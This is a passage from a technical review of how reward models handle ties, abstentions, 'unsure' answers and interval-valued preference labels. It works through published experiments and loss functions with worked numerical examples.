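*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) later applied the Rao-Kupper loss to video. It found that a plain Bradley-Terry reward model often gave tied videos very different scores, while a model trained with the Rao-Kupper loss scored them similarly and still separated clear winners from losers. Training tied pairs towards a preference probability of 0.5 should also bring their scores closer, so the result is better evidence for training on ties than for the Rao-Kupper loss in particular.

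In *SoliReward* (2025), annotators labelled videos one at a time, for instance for deformed bodies, and the researchers paired the videos afterwards. Adding 150,000 ties between bad videos to the ties between good ones made the reward model less accurate and led to worse videos. Two videos can both show deformed bodies, but one may be more deformed than the other. Ties inferred from ratings have the same problem, since people often prefer one of two equally rated responses.

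### How many ties to include

Liu and colleagues' theory of unbiased soft labels covers ties, which it treats as labels of 0.5. They tested how the share of ties affects a reward model, again using a larger reward model to simulate the labels. They varied the share of pairs labeled 0.5 while keeping the training set at 32,768 pairs. The cross-entropy columns measure how far the trained model's probabilities are from the larger model's, so lower is better.

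| Share of ties | Llama 1B, same dataset | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Llama 1B, cross-entropy | Gemma 2B, same dataset | Gemma 2B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 1.04 | 93.6% | 83.2% | 6.48 |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 0.33 | 94.7% | 84.9% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 0.42 | 95.3% | 82.8% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 0.53 | 95.2% | 82.4% | 0.61 |
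| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 0.69 | 48.1% | 49.3% | 0.69 |

Accuracy hardly changes as the share of ties rises from 0% to 75%. On RewardBench, the best share is 75% for Llama and 25% for Gemma, and most of the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Replacing three quarters of the clear preferences with ties lowered accuracy very little, so the models must have learned something from the ties. When every pair is a tie, a model can reach the lowest possible loss by giving all responses the same score. Both models did so, as the cross-entropy of 0.69 (log 2) shows.

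The large fall in cross-entropy is partly due to how the researchers simulated the labels. If the larger model gives A a 65% chance, the sampling scheme labels the pair a tie 70% of the time and a win for A 30% of the time, but never a win for B. Without the ties, the labels therefore contain no disagreement, and nothing stops the gaps from growing. Real annotators sometimes pick B, which would limit the gaps even if the developer dropped every tie.

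The sampling scheme also explains why Gemma does best at 50%. The researchers chose their settings so that ties would make up about half of the full dataset, and the labels average to the larger model's probabilities only at that natural share. Llama's figures are harder to interpret because its cross-entropy of 0.33 is far below the 0.57 that models trained on the exact probabilities reached in the earlier experiment. The researchers probably measured it against more confident reference labels.

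They argue that their own loss doesn't need a tie model, because a reward model only has to score responses, not predict how often people will call a tie, and because λ is one more number to tune. The second reason is weaker now that developers can learn the thresholds from the data. The first doesn't account for the bias in the gaps. Someone who trains towards 0.5 doesn't need to choose λ but still assumes that ties don't shift the average answer, which is false for both kinds of annotator in the table of gaps above.

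The treatment of ties made little difference in *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), which uses preferences to train a world model, a network that predicts what happens next in an environment, instead of a reward model. A program compared two predictions and called a tie when their errors were identical. The researchers either left these ties out or trained towards 0.5, in three small puzzle environments with two methods of choosing what to compare. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game, including ties lowered the error from 0.115 to 0.086 with one method and raised it from 0.078 to 0.085 with the other. Most differences were within the margin of error. Because the program registered even very small differences, dropping ties couldn't bias the estimated gaps as it can when people overlook such differences.

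### Making ties on purpose

A developer can also create ties to stop a model from rewarding the wrong things. A spurious feature is a property such as length or formatting that goes along with quality in the training data but doesn't make a response better. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, propose tie training, which has three steps:

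1. Build pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in spurious features, such as the same explanation of leap years with and without emojis.
2. Pick the winner of each pair at random.
3. Add these pairs to the ordinary preferences and train with the usual loss.

Suppose the model scores the version with emojis 1 point higher. If the random label agrees, the slope of the loss is −0.27, which pushes the gap wider, and if it disagrees, the slope is +0.73, which pushes the gap narrower with more force. On average, training narrows the gap until the two versions score the same. The quality of the explanation is identical in both, so its influence on the gap cancels out. Labeling ordinary ties by coin flip shrinks gaps in the same way and distorts them, but here the correct gap is zero.

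Moya and colleagues analysed this for DPO with a score that is a weighted sum of fixed features, assuming that gaps stay small. They proved that training on ordinary preferences generally puts some weight on spurious features, even with unlimited data, either because winners have more of the feature on average or because the feature is correlated with real quality. But if people's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and depended only on quality features that the model can represent, the spurious weight would fall to zero with unlimited data. The problem arises when the feature still helps to predict the winner once quality is taken into account.

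Tie training shrinks the weight. If ties make up a share s of the data, the differences in the spurious feature have variance v in ordinary pairs and w in ties, and all spurious features vary equally, the remaining weight is at most

(1 − s)v / ((1 − s)v + s·w)

of its original size. When w is five times v, 10% ties reduce the weight to 64% or less, and 25% reduce it to 37.5% or less. It never reaches zero while ordinary preferences keep pushing it up. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) makes this point about random labels and instead labels its extra pairs so that their bias cancels the bias in the ordinary ones. That can remove more of the weight, but only if the developer has estimated the bias correctly, whereas random labels need no estimate.

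### A test with reversed correlations

To test tie training on a language model, Moya and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees, didn't matter but were almost perfectly correlated with quality in the training data. The researchers then tested the model with that correlation intact, removed and reversed. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post about the paper, also gives results for ties whose irrelevant details barely differed.

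| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With 30% ties, small spurious differences | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties, large spurious differences | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Ties with large spurious differences raised accuracy under the reversed correlation by 22.5 points without lowering accuracy on familiar data. The models trained with ties had more data in total, but that can't explain the 10-point difference between the two kinds of tie. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, increasing the number of ordinary preferences from 2,000 to 128,000 left accuracy under reversed correlations at about 25%. Accuracy reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data.

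The last model did better with the correlation reversed than with no correlation, probably because a small leftover weight on lobby size does little harm when lobby size is the exact reverse of quality. The weight then narrows the gap between two hotels' scores without changing which is ahead, whereas a random lobby size can change which of two closely matched hotels scores higher.

Some readers of the post objected that the method just removes the correlation from the dataset. It more or less does, but it doesn't require a list of the features to remove. If equally good responses differ in tone, layout and length, random labels reduce the weight on all three. A developer could instead examine each near-tie and label the slightly better response, but the researchers reply that a spurious feature is likely to sway this kind of judgment.

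The same reply raises a problem with ties that annotators declare themselves. If annotators treat extra length as worth half a point of quality, they will call it a tie when the shorter response is really half a point better, and training on that tie teaches the model the same bias. Tie training depends on the responses really being equal in quality, so it is safer to make the second response by editing the first than to collect pairs that people call equal. In the discussion under the post, the researchers accept that the method can't correct errors in the best judgment available to the developer.

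### Choosing the most useful ties

Training on every possible tie is expensive, and many ties teach the model nothing. If a model already gives the versions with and without emojis the same score, the average slope of the loss is zero. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this to choose which ties to keep:

1. Train a model on the ordinary preferences alone.
2. Take preferred responses from the dataset and change only their spurious features. Pair each original with its edited version.
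3. Compute the gap that the trained model gives each pair, and keep the pairs with the largest gaps in either direction.
4. Label those pairs at random and train a new model from the original starting point on the preferences and the selected ties.

The expected benefit of a tie with gap m is proportional to m·tanh(m/2) if the spurious differences are normally distributed and vary in the same pattern as in the ordinary pairs. A tie with a gap of 2 should then be about 76 times as useful as one with a gap of 0.2. The researchers also derived a more precise rule, which estimates how each tie would change the trained model's reliance on spurious features. It needs gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature, while the simple rule needs only the scores.

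They tested both rules on the hotel task and on a second task with emojis, in which the safer of two responses was always correct. The safer response usually had more emojis in training but fewer in the test. The table gives accuracy with the correlations reversed, using 500 ties.

| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

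On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The more precise rule gave similar results on hotels and slightly worse ones on emojis, so the extra work it requires seems hard to justify. Selection helps less as the budget approaches the size of the whole pool, since every method then uses the same ties.

Both tasks have spurious features that a program can edit without affecting quality. Length is harder to edit this way, because cutting the sentence about century years from the leap-year explanation also makes it less complete. Mistaking unequal responses for ties does more harm under the selection rule, which picks the pairs with the largest gaps in reward. A large gap may arise because the reward model relies on a spurious feature, or because one response really is better. In the second case, random labels would teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality.

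## Answers of "unsure" and skipped comparisons

Unlike a tie, an answer of "unsure" or a skipped comparison gives no verdict on the pair, and why the annotator gave none matters for training.

| Reason for no verdict | Example | Evidence about the reward gap | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responses seem equal | Both proofs are correct and equally clear | The gap is probably small | Treat as a tie |
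| They are good in ways that the annotator can't trade off | One proof is shorter, the other teaches more | Little, since the conflict is between two qualities | Ask about each quality separately |
| The annotator can't judge them | The annotator doesn't know the mathematics | None | Drop the answer and ask someone else |
| The annotator is saving effort | The proofs are long and the pay is fixed | None | Drop the answer and check the annotator's other work |

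Annotators may also decline to choose because both responses are bad. That suggests low scores for both, but not which score should be higher.

Equality and an unresolved trade-off are easy to confuse. One test is to improve one response slightly, for example by fixing a typo, and ask again. If the proofs were equal, the annotator should now prefer the improved one. An annotator who was torn between brevity and teaching value will probably still be torn. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, make a similar distinction between principles that conflict and principles that favour neither response. Principles conflict when, for instance, "Take an aspirin" is the more helpful answer but "See a doctor" is better at referring people to experts. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o check response pairs from two safety datasets against 21 principles, and it found a conflict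 in 15% to 20% of pairs. People can often settle such conflicts, so the share of pairs that are impossible to compare may be smaller.

Offering an "unsure" button also assumes that people know when to use it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices between unfamiliar texts, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* draws on decades of research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on. In its analysis, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Some annotators with no real preference will therefore pick a winner even when they could abstain.

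### What merged answers cost

Many interfaces put several of these reasons under one label. In the data for *Llama 2*, annotators had to pick the better response before they could rate it "negligibly better / unsure", so guesses entered the training data as preferences. Meta's reward models matched only 52% to 55% of the picks in this category. This may be because nearly everyone had a faint preference, or because a few people had a clear one and the rest guessed. The category grew as Llama 2 improved and its responses became harder to tell apart. The scale in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* no longer had an "unsure" level.

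Other annotation forms offer different options. A human audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) had a separate button for ties but combined "both bad" with "cannot judge". Wang and colleagues offered no "unsure" option for HelpSteer3-Preference, and removed a pair if any annotator answered "neither response is valid". If each of five annotators independently had a 5% chance of giving that answer, this rule would remove about 23% of pairs.

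To see what merging can cost, suppose that one proof is correct and the other has a subtle error. Experts would prefer the correct proof 90% of the time, a reward gap of log 9 ≈ 2.20. But 60% of the annotators can't follow either proof, and the developer codes their answers as 0.5, as if they had called a tie. The average target is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66,

and the fitted gap is log(0.66/0.34) ≈ 0.66. With a penalty strength of β = 1, reinforcement learning would multiply the odds of writing the correct proof by 1.9 instead of 9. Even if every expert preferred the correct proof, the target would be only 0.70.

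This shrinkage is worst for the qualities that are hardest to judge. Suppose only 5% of annotators can't spot a spelling mistake, and the rest also prefer the clean response 90% of the time. The target is then 0.88 and the gap is 1.99. The reward model would give the spelling mistake three times as much weight as the error in the proof, although annotators who can spot the flaw prefer the better response equally often in both cases.

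Removing the "unsure" button doesn't solve the problem. If the 60% who would have pressed it flip a coin instead, the average target is still 0.66, and if they choose the longer or more confident proof, the result could be worse. The damage may also be hard to see in the usual tests. In experiments on reward models with up to 2 billion parameters, Wu had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the labels to halve the reward signal, but accuracy on pairs barely changed. Coin flips by 60% of annotators would reverse about 30% of the labels.

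### When dropping abstentions is safe

In the proof example, dropping the abstentions restores the correct gap, because 90% of the remaining answers favour the correct proof. This works only if the people who abstained would have had the same preferences as those who answered, had they been able to judge the pair.

Let p be the share of people who would choose A if they could judge, and let a_A and a_B be the shares of A's and B's supporters who actually answer. Among the answers, the odds of A against B are p·a_A to (1 − p)·a_B, so the fitted gap is

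log(p/(1 − p)) + log(a_A/a_B).

The second term, the bias, is zero when both groups are equally likely to answer. Statisticians call this condition missing at random. More precisely, it means that abstention may depend on anything the developer has recorded and accounts for, such as the topic or the annotator's training, but not on the hidden preference itself.

In the leap-year pair, 75% of people prefer the full explanation. If half of them abstain because they want to check the rule about century years, while only 10% of those who prefer the short answer abstain, then 62.5% of the remaining answers favour the full explanation, and the gap falls from 1.10 to 0.51. If 70% of the full explanation's supporters abstained, the gap would be zero. When people abstain because a pair is close, dropping their answers can instead make the gap too wide, as happens with dropped ties.

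Whether abstentions are missing at random can also depend on whose preferences the developer wants. For example, mathematicians may answer more often than other people and prefer shorter proofs. Dropping abstentions then shifts the reward model towards mathematicians' preferences, which is useful for finding errors but not for writing explanations for the public. If the developer knows which annotators are mathematicians, giving their answers less weight can correct the imbalance.

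Even when dropping unsure answers and skipped comparisons introduces no bias, it leaves fewer judgments to train on. If 40% of people answer, the developer needs 2.5 times as many annotators to get the same number of judgments. Dropping also removes pairs that nobody feels able to judge, so the reward model has to generalize from easier pairs to score such responses.

Coarsening at random extends the missing-at-random assumption to vague answers, which narrow the verdict to a set of possibilities. It assumes that everyone whose true verdict lies in that set is equally likely to give the vague answer. A complete abstention leaves every verdict possible, and in that case the assumption is the same as missing at random.

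A button labelled "equal or can't tell" usually violates this condition. Suppose 20% of annotators can't judge a pair, while the rest split 45% for A, 15% for B and 40% for a tie. Everyone who sees a tie presses the button, but of those who prefer A, or would if they could judge, only 20% press it. Overall, 52% of annotators press the button. Dropping their answers gives a gap of 1.10, and coding them as 0.5 gives 0.49. With separate buttons, the developer could drop only the 20% who can't judge and train the ties towards 0.5, which gives 0.62. Training ties towards 0.5 is also biased, but separate buttons would let the developer use a proper tie model instead.

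### Modelling who answers

Instead of dropping abstentions, a developer could predict them along with the preferences. In the simplest joint model, an annotator abstains with probability q and otherwise chooses A with probability σ(Δ):

P(abstain) = q, P(A) = (1 − q)·σ(Δ), P(B) = (1 − q)·σ(−Δ).

The loss for an answer of A is −log(1 − q) − log σ(Δ), where q is the probability that the annotator abstains and Δ is the reward for A minus the reward for B. If q depends only on the annotator and the topic, and separate networks predict q and Δ, training on this loss gives the same reward gaps as dropping abstentions. The developer can still use the estimate of q to decide whom to ask next.

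A joint model of preferences and abstentions changes the estimated reward gaps only if it connects the two. For example, it could assume that people are more likely to answer when the gap is large, so that an abstention is evidence of a small gap. But it is hard to tell whether people abstained because the two responses were close or because the topic was difficult. If the close pairs are also the most technical ones, both explanations predict the same abstentions.

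A more general model gives A's and B's supporters different chances of answering, but the data then can't determine the gap. In the proof example, 36% of annotators choose the correct proof, 4% choose the flawed one and 60% abstain. The model fits these answers perfectly with a gap of 2.20 if the abstainers share the others' preferences, −0.58 if they would all choose the flawed proof, or 3.18 if they would all choose the correct one.

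To identify the gap, a developer needs something that changes whether people answer without changing what they prefer. One option is to remove the "unsure" button for a random group. Suppose that 60% of people answer when they have the button, and 70% of those choose A, while everyone answers without it and 60% choose A. The people who would have abstained must then choose A in (0.60 − 0.60 × 0.70)/0.40 = 45% of cases, so they lean slightly towards B. This works when people abstain because they are reluctant to commit. If they lack knowledge, forcing them to choose reveals only how they guess, and sending a random sample of the skipped pairs to experts would be better.

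### Choosing questions for people who may abstain

Abstentions matter even more in active learning, where an algorithm uses earlier answers to decide what to ask next. *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2019) covers annotators who have blind spots. Its algorithms separately estimate the correct label and the annotator's chance of abstaining. The algorithms assume in advance that the two are independent, so an abstention changes only the second estimate, though it still uses up one of a fixed number of questions.

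One of their algorithms scores each possible question by how much it expects to learn about both the labels and the annotator's habits. For a question with two equally likely answers and a predicted abstention rate r, the score is

1 − r² − (1 − r)²/2.

This is 0.5 when the annotator will certainly answer, 0.67 when r is one third, and 0 when the annotator will certainly abstain. The algorithm therefore avoids questions it knows the annotator won't answer, but seeks some risk of abstention to learn where the annotator abstains. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it gets at least 63% of the best achievable average score on their measure of learning. That measure may give much more weight to learning an annotator's habits than a reward-model developer would.

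Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, study abstentions that carry information about the answer. Suppose a developer wants to find the length at which an explanation becomes too long for most people. Their algorithm would work roughly as follows:

1. Start with a range of lengths and ask people about explanations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along it.
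2. If people answer significantly more often at the quarter point than at the midpoint, conclude that the boundary is closer to the midpoint, and discard the first quarter of the range. Do the reverse at the other end.
3. Use the actual answers in the same way when they settle the question sooner, and repeat with the smaller range.

As questions get closer to the boundary, a person can answer fewer of them, and the algorithm needs fewer questions if the person abstains on the rest than if they flip a coin. To find the boundary to within an error ε, it needs about ε^(−γ) questions if the person abstains and ε^(−2γ) if they guess, ignoring constants and logarithms. The exponent γ describes how quickly people become able to answer as questions move away from the boundary. With γ = 1 and an error of 1%, the algorithm needs about 100 questions with abstention and 10,000 with guessing.

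This large advantage depends on why people abstain. Yan and colleagues assume that abstention never becomes less common towards the boundary. If it is equally common on both sides, it gives no information about the boundary's location. If tired annotators skip the longest explanations, abstentions will peak in the wrong place and mislead the search. The result is a good argument against making annotators guess on close cases, but it doesn't apply when they abstain because they lack the knowledge to judge.

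### From robot clips to reward models

An early system for training deep networks on human preferences separated ties from abstentions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games. People could choose a clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". The researchers trained the reward model to predict a 0.5 probability of preference for each clip in a tie, and left "can't tell" comparisons out of the training data.

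In their instructions for a task where a pendulum should point upwards, two fallen pendulums were a tie, while a pendulum off the side of the screen was often a reason to answer "can't tell". For Atari, the researchers had people play each game for five minutes before judging it and asked them to use "can't tell" only when truly confused. Training people beforehand supplies missing knowledge, but discouraging them from answering "can't tell" may just make them guess more.

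Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers were random, which changes the predicted preference to 0.9·σ(Δ) + 0.05. This kind of correction would recover the full gap in the proof example if the developer knew that 60% of annotators were guessing. With the rate fixed at 10%, the gap would rise only from 0.66 to 0.74.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested learning from imperfect teachers by simulating them. The simulated teachers compare clips using each clip's true reward. One skips a pair when both clips score below a threshold, another calls a tie when the scores are close, and others make mistakes. On a task with a four-legged robot, the teachers that skipped pairs or called ties were more useful than one that always picked the true winner. Wrong answers often made the robots perform worse.

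Calling close pairs equal probably helps because the usual loss pushes the predicted rewards far apart even when one clip is only slightly better. The result for skipping is harder to interpret because the rule removes pairs in which both clips are bad, while the paper's discussion describes them as pairs with similar behaviour. The program uses the true rewards to decide when to call a pair equal or skip it, so it doesn't represent a person who can't tell which clip is better.

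In another test on the four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues had the learning algorithm choose pairs for which its reward model's predictions were uncertain. The teacher called more of these pairs ties, but the robot performed better than it did with other ways of choosing pairs. Avoiding every pair that might not get a winner can therefore exclude useful comparisons.

Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 train reward models on people's abstentions. The closest is *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which also concerns robots. When someone says that two clips are too similar to compare, the method leaves the pair out of the reward model's loss but uses it to train a second network. This network maps clips so that those people can't tell apart are close together and clearly different ones are far apart. The method then favours pairs that are far apart when selecting the next comparisons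 to ask about.

With simulated teachers, *CLARIFY* did better than five earlier methods in 17 of 18 comparisons, covering nine tasks and two levels of skipping. At the higher level, the robot turned a dial successfully 79% of the time, against 63% for the next best method. Mu and colleagues also report gains with human annotators. But their method differs from the others in several ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the value of the skipped answers. The method also assumes that people skip because two clips are similar. If someone skipped because they couldn't follow the two proofs, the map would place a correct proof next to a flawed one.

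No published experiment on language models seems to have collected people's abstentions, recorded the reasons for them, and compared dropping them with coding them as 0.5 or modelling them. The case for separate buttons therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic and on evidence from other tasks.

### Recording how unsure people are

In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked 480 people whether images of handwritten digits could be each digit from 0 to 9, with "yes", "no" and "unsure" as the possible answers. They gave "yes" a weight of 1 and "unsure" a weight of either 1 or 0.5, then rescaled each person's answers to add up to 1. If someone answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9, the label is 50% for each digit when "unsure" has a weight of 1, and 67% for 4 and 33% for 9 when it has a weight of 0.5.

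People chose "unsure" more often when the images were harder. On average, 14% of annotators were unsure about at least one digit in an ordinary image, and 42% in an artificially ambiguous one. Soft labels from people improved accuracy somewhat, but helped more with calibration on difficult images and with the stability of training. The comparison was with majority votes from the same people, so the benefit doesn't come just from correcting old labels. The choice of weight for "unsure" made little difference to accuracy.

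The study supports offering an "unsure" option but not treating every "unsure" as a soft preference. Its annotators all knew what digits look like, and attention checks removed careless ones, so most of the remaining doubt came from the images. Annotators who are unsure whether an image is a 9 also still consider 9 possible and may have ruled out other digits, while those who are unsure about a whole comparison haven't ruled out any answer.

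*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) proposes recording doubt in more detail, which in principle separates a balanced opinion from the lack of one. For each response, annotators set one slider for support and another for opposition, which together can't exceed 100%. The remainder counts as hesitation. For example, 40% support and 40% opposition is a neutral judgment with 20% hesitation, while 30% support and 20% opposition is an uncertain judgment with 50% hesitation.

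Du reports better results than with binary choices or five-point scales:

| Measure | Binary | Five-point scale | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Agreement with own answers a week later | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Seconds per example | 45.2 | 52.8 | 38.1 |
| Accuracy of the trained preference model | 74.2% | 75.8% | 78.9% |

The evidence is weak because each format had a different group of five annotators, and the differences could be due to one group being more careful. Setting several sliders also took less time than picking a winner, which is surprising.

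The agreement figures aren't comparable either. Du's formula for the sliders subtracts the average distance between annotators from 1, but the printed version divides by twice the number of pairs. This halves the distance, so two annotators with completely opposite answers would still score 0.5. If Du used the formula as printed, correcting it lowers the sliders' agreement from 0.79 to 0.58. One of the formulas for combining answers also looks wrong, because it turns a single answer with 80% support into one with 20%.

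A more basic problem with the sliders is that annotators never report their hesitation directly. Someone who barely moves either slider gets a high hesitation score, whether they are torn between the responses, don't understand them or are in a hurry.

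## Ranges and sets of possible answers

Asking annotators for a range records doubt more directly than Du's sliders do. For the leap-year pair, an annotator might say that between 60% and 85% of people would prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this puts the reward gap between log(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41 and log(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73. Another annotator might answer "A is better or it's a tie", which rules out B being better but leaves two possible answers.

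Most methods for learning from ranges and sets of possible answers assume that one exact answer exists and that the annotator knows it only roughly. Hüllermeier (2013), in *Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations*, contrasts this case with quantities that a range describes better than any single number. The assumption holds for the share of people who prefer A, which is a single number. But an annotator who answers "slightly to much better" may mean slightly better for experts and much better for beginners, in which case no single rating is correct.

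### Three losses for one interval

Call the ends of the interval l and u. The projection loss is zero inside the interval and equals the distance to the nearest end outside it:

L = max(0, l − Δ, Δ − u).

The interval-censored likelihood assumes that the annotator had a noisy impression of the gap, which fell somewhere in the interval. With logistic noise, the loss is

L = −log[σ(u − Δ) − σ(l − Δ)].

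This is the ordered logit formula, except that each answer has its own two endpoints. Medical statisticians use this kind of likelihood when they know only that a disease began between two check-ups.

The minimax approach guards against the worst value in the interval, so its loss is the distance to the farther end:

L = max(|Δ − l|, |Δ − u|).

Suppose the annotator's interval is 0.41 to 1.73 and the reward model gives A a lead of 3. The table also shows the losses at a lead of 1.10, which is inside the interval.

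| Loss | At a gap of 3 | At a gap of 1.10 | Lowest at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 1.27 | 0 | Any gap from 0.41 to 1.73 |
| Interval-censored | 1.89 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| Minimax | 2.59 | 0.69 | 1.07 |

All three losses push a gap of 3 down. The projection loss is flat inside the interval, so similar pairs can determine where the gap ends up. The other two losses pull the gap towards the midpoint, although the annotator never said that the middle was more likely than the ends.

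The interval-censored loss depends on how much noise the developer assumes. Dividing both distances in the formula by a noise level s and multiplying the loss by s gives a family of losses that approaches the projection loss as s shrinks to zero. The projection loss therefore suits annotators whose ranges nearly always contain the truth.

*Boosting methods for interval-censored data with regression and classification* (2026) instead adjusts the squared-error loss so that its average over intervals equals the average that exact values would have given. This requires an estimate of how the hidden values are distributed.

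Intervals also complicate testing. *Survival regression with accelerated failure time model in XGBoost* (2020) counts a prediction as accurate if it falls between the bounds. When the intervals are wide, a model can score well by that measure even if its predictions are far from the true values.

### When many intervals reveal the exact value

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Regression with Interval Targets*, give the example of guessing someone's age from a photo. The wrinkles in a picture of the footballer Pelé are enough to tell that he was between 40 and 70, but not that he was 58. The researchers proved that, given unlimited data, training with the projection loss leads to the correct values if some model in the class being trained can predict every true value exactly and the ambiguity degree is below 1. The ambiguity degree is the highest probability that any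 particular wrong value falls in the same interval as the true one.

Overlapping intervals can gradually rule out wrong values. If one interval for the leap-year pair is 60% to 85% and another is 70% to 90%, only 70% to 85% remains. Cheng and colleagues suggest having a program draw random intervals and ask annotators whether each contains the true value, because random endpoints eventually exclude every wrong value. If people instead always give a range of ten percentage points either side of the truth, more answers never narrow it.

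Read literally, the condition fails even for random intervals, because a value extremely close to the true value almost always falls in the same interval. The argument about unlimited data still works, since it requires only that each wrong value have some chance of being excluded.

In their tests on photos with known ages, the projection loss gave an average error of 8.36 years when intervals were up to 30 years wide, against 8.38 for training on midpoints. With intervals up to 70 years wide, the errors were 8.92 and 9.57. Midpoints are therefore a reasonable shortcut for narrow intervals. The researchers also used human ratings of sentence similarity, but a program generated the intervals in both datasets.

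### How smoothness narrows an interval

*Learning from Interval Targets* (Pukdee, Ke and Gupta, 2025) doesn't need the condition on the ambiguity degree. It also assumes that each input has one exact value, which always lies within the input's interval. Its main idea is that a smooth model can't give very different predictions for similar inputs, so an interval for one input limits the predictions for nearby inputs.

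Suppose the leap-year pair has an interval of 0.41 to 1.73, a similar pair has an interval of 1.20 to 3.00, and the model's gaps for the two pairs can differ by at most 0.2. The leap-year gap must then be at least 1.00, and the other gap at most 1.93. The width of the leap-year interval shrinks from 1.32 to 0.73 without another question about that pair.

More generally, a model is m-Lipschitz if its predictions for two inputs at a distance d never differ by more than m·d. An input x′ with the interval l′ to u′ then limits the prediction f(x) for an input x at that distance:

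l′ − m·d ≤ f(x) ≤ u′ + m·d.

The narrowed interval is the overlap of these limits over all possible x′. A trained model may predict values slightly outside some intervals, so Pukdee and colleagues add a buffer at each end. The buffer stays small because a smooth model that predicts far outside the narrowed interval at one input must also do so at neighbouring inputs, which would raise its average projection loss.

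Their main theorem bounds the average absolute error of a model that minimises the projection loss on n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for any τ above 0,

error ≤ W + τ + Γ(τ)·(D + M·√ln(1/δ))/√n.

W is the average width of the narrowed intervals, and D and M are constants. Γ(τ) is large when few inputs give limits close to the tightest ones. For example, Γ(τ) is 10 if a tenth of inputs give a limit within τ of the tightest one at each end.

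More data shrinks every term in the error bound except W, the average width of the narrowed intervals. If W is 0.73, as in the leap-year example, the bound never falls below 0.73, which corresponds to the difference between 73% and 85% of people preferring A. The actual error can be lower, but the researchers show that for some classes of model it can be as large as W.

The theorem needs the class to contain the true function, every model in the class to be m-Lipschitz, and the values to be bounded. It also needs the Rademacher complexity, the measure of how easily a class fits noise, to fall in proportion to 1/√n. A second theorem drops the requirement that the class contain the true function. If the best available model has an average error of OPT, the bound with unlimited data becomes

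OPT + W + 2τ + 2·OPT·Γ(τ).

With OPT = 0.1 and Γ(τ) = 10, the last term alone is 2, which is too large to be useful for reward gaps. A smaller m narrows the intervals but makes it more likely that no model in the class fits well.

### Guarding against the worst case

For absolute error, the minimax loss equals the distance from the prediction to the interval's midpoint plus half the interval's width. The width is fixed, so minimising this loss is the same as training on midpoints. An example adapted from *Learning from Interval Targets* shows that this can produce a large error. Suppose a model must give three near-identical pairs the same gap, the true gap is 0, and the intervals are −9 to 1, −9 to 1 and −1 to 2. The midpoints are −4, −4 and 0.5, so the minimax loss is lowest at a gap of −4, even though only gaps between −1 and 1 fit all three intervals.

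Pukdee and colleagues therefore consider only worst cases that some model in the class could produce while staying inside every interval. In the example, those are gaps from −1 to 1, and the best guess is 0. This version is hard to compute, so they approximate it by training several models with the projection loss, then training a final model to stay close to all their predictions.

The table gives average errors on five public datasets. The researchers knew the exact values and drew a random interval around each one, with the true value equally likely to be anywhere inside it.

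| Quantity to predict | Widest possible interval | Projection | Minimax (midpoints) | Close to several models' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of abalone | 30 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.52 |
| Airfoil noise | 30 | 2.46 | 2.65 | 2.42 |
| Concrete strength | 90 | 5.75 | 7.34 | 5.43 |
| House prices | 120 | 5.17 | 6.88 | 5.05 |
| Power plant output | 90 | 3.40 | 3.47 | 3.33 |

The models were strikingly accurate, given that the widest intervals were about as wide as the full range of values in each dataset. The ranking of the methods depended on where the true value lay in the interval. Midpoints worked better when it was near the middle, and every method did worse when it was always at the same end. Human annotators who habitually give ranges that are too low would cause that kind of error.

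Limiting how sharply the network's output can change with its input, known as a Lipschitz limit, also helped. Networks with this limit did significantly better than ordinary ones on 14 of 18 further datasets. On one of the other four, the limit raised the error from 25.1 to 29.8. The best limit was always looser than the one the researchers estimated from the training data, so a developer would have to tune it. Tuning is harder with only intervals to check against, because the developer can detect an error only when a prediction falls outside its interval.

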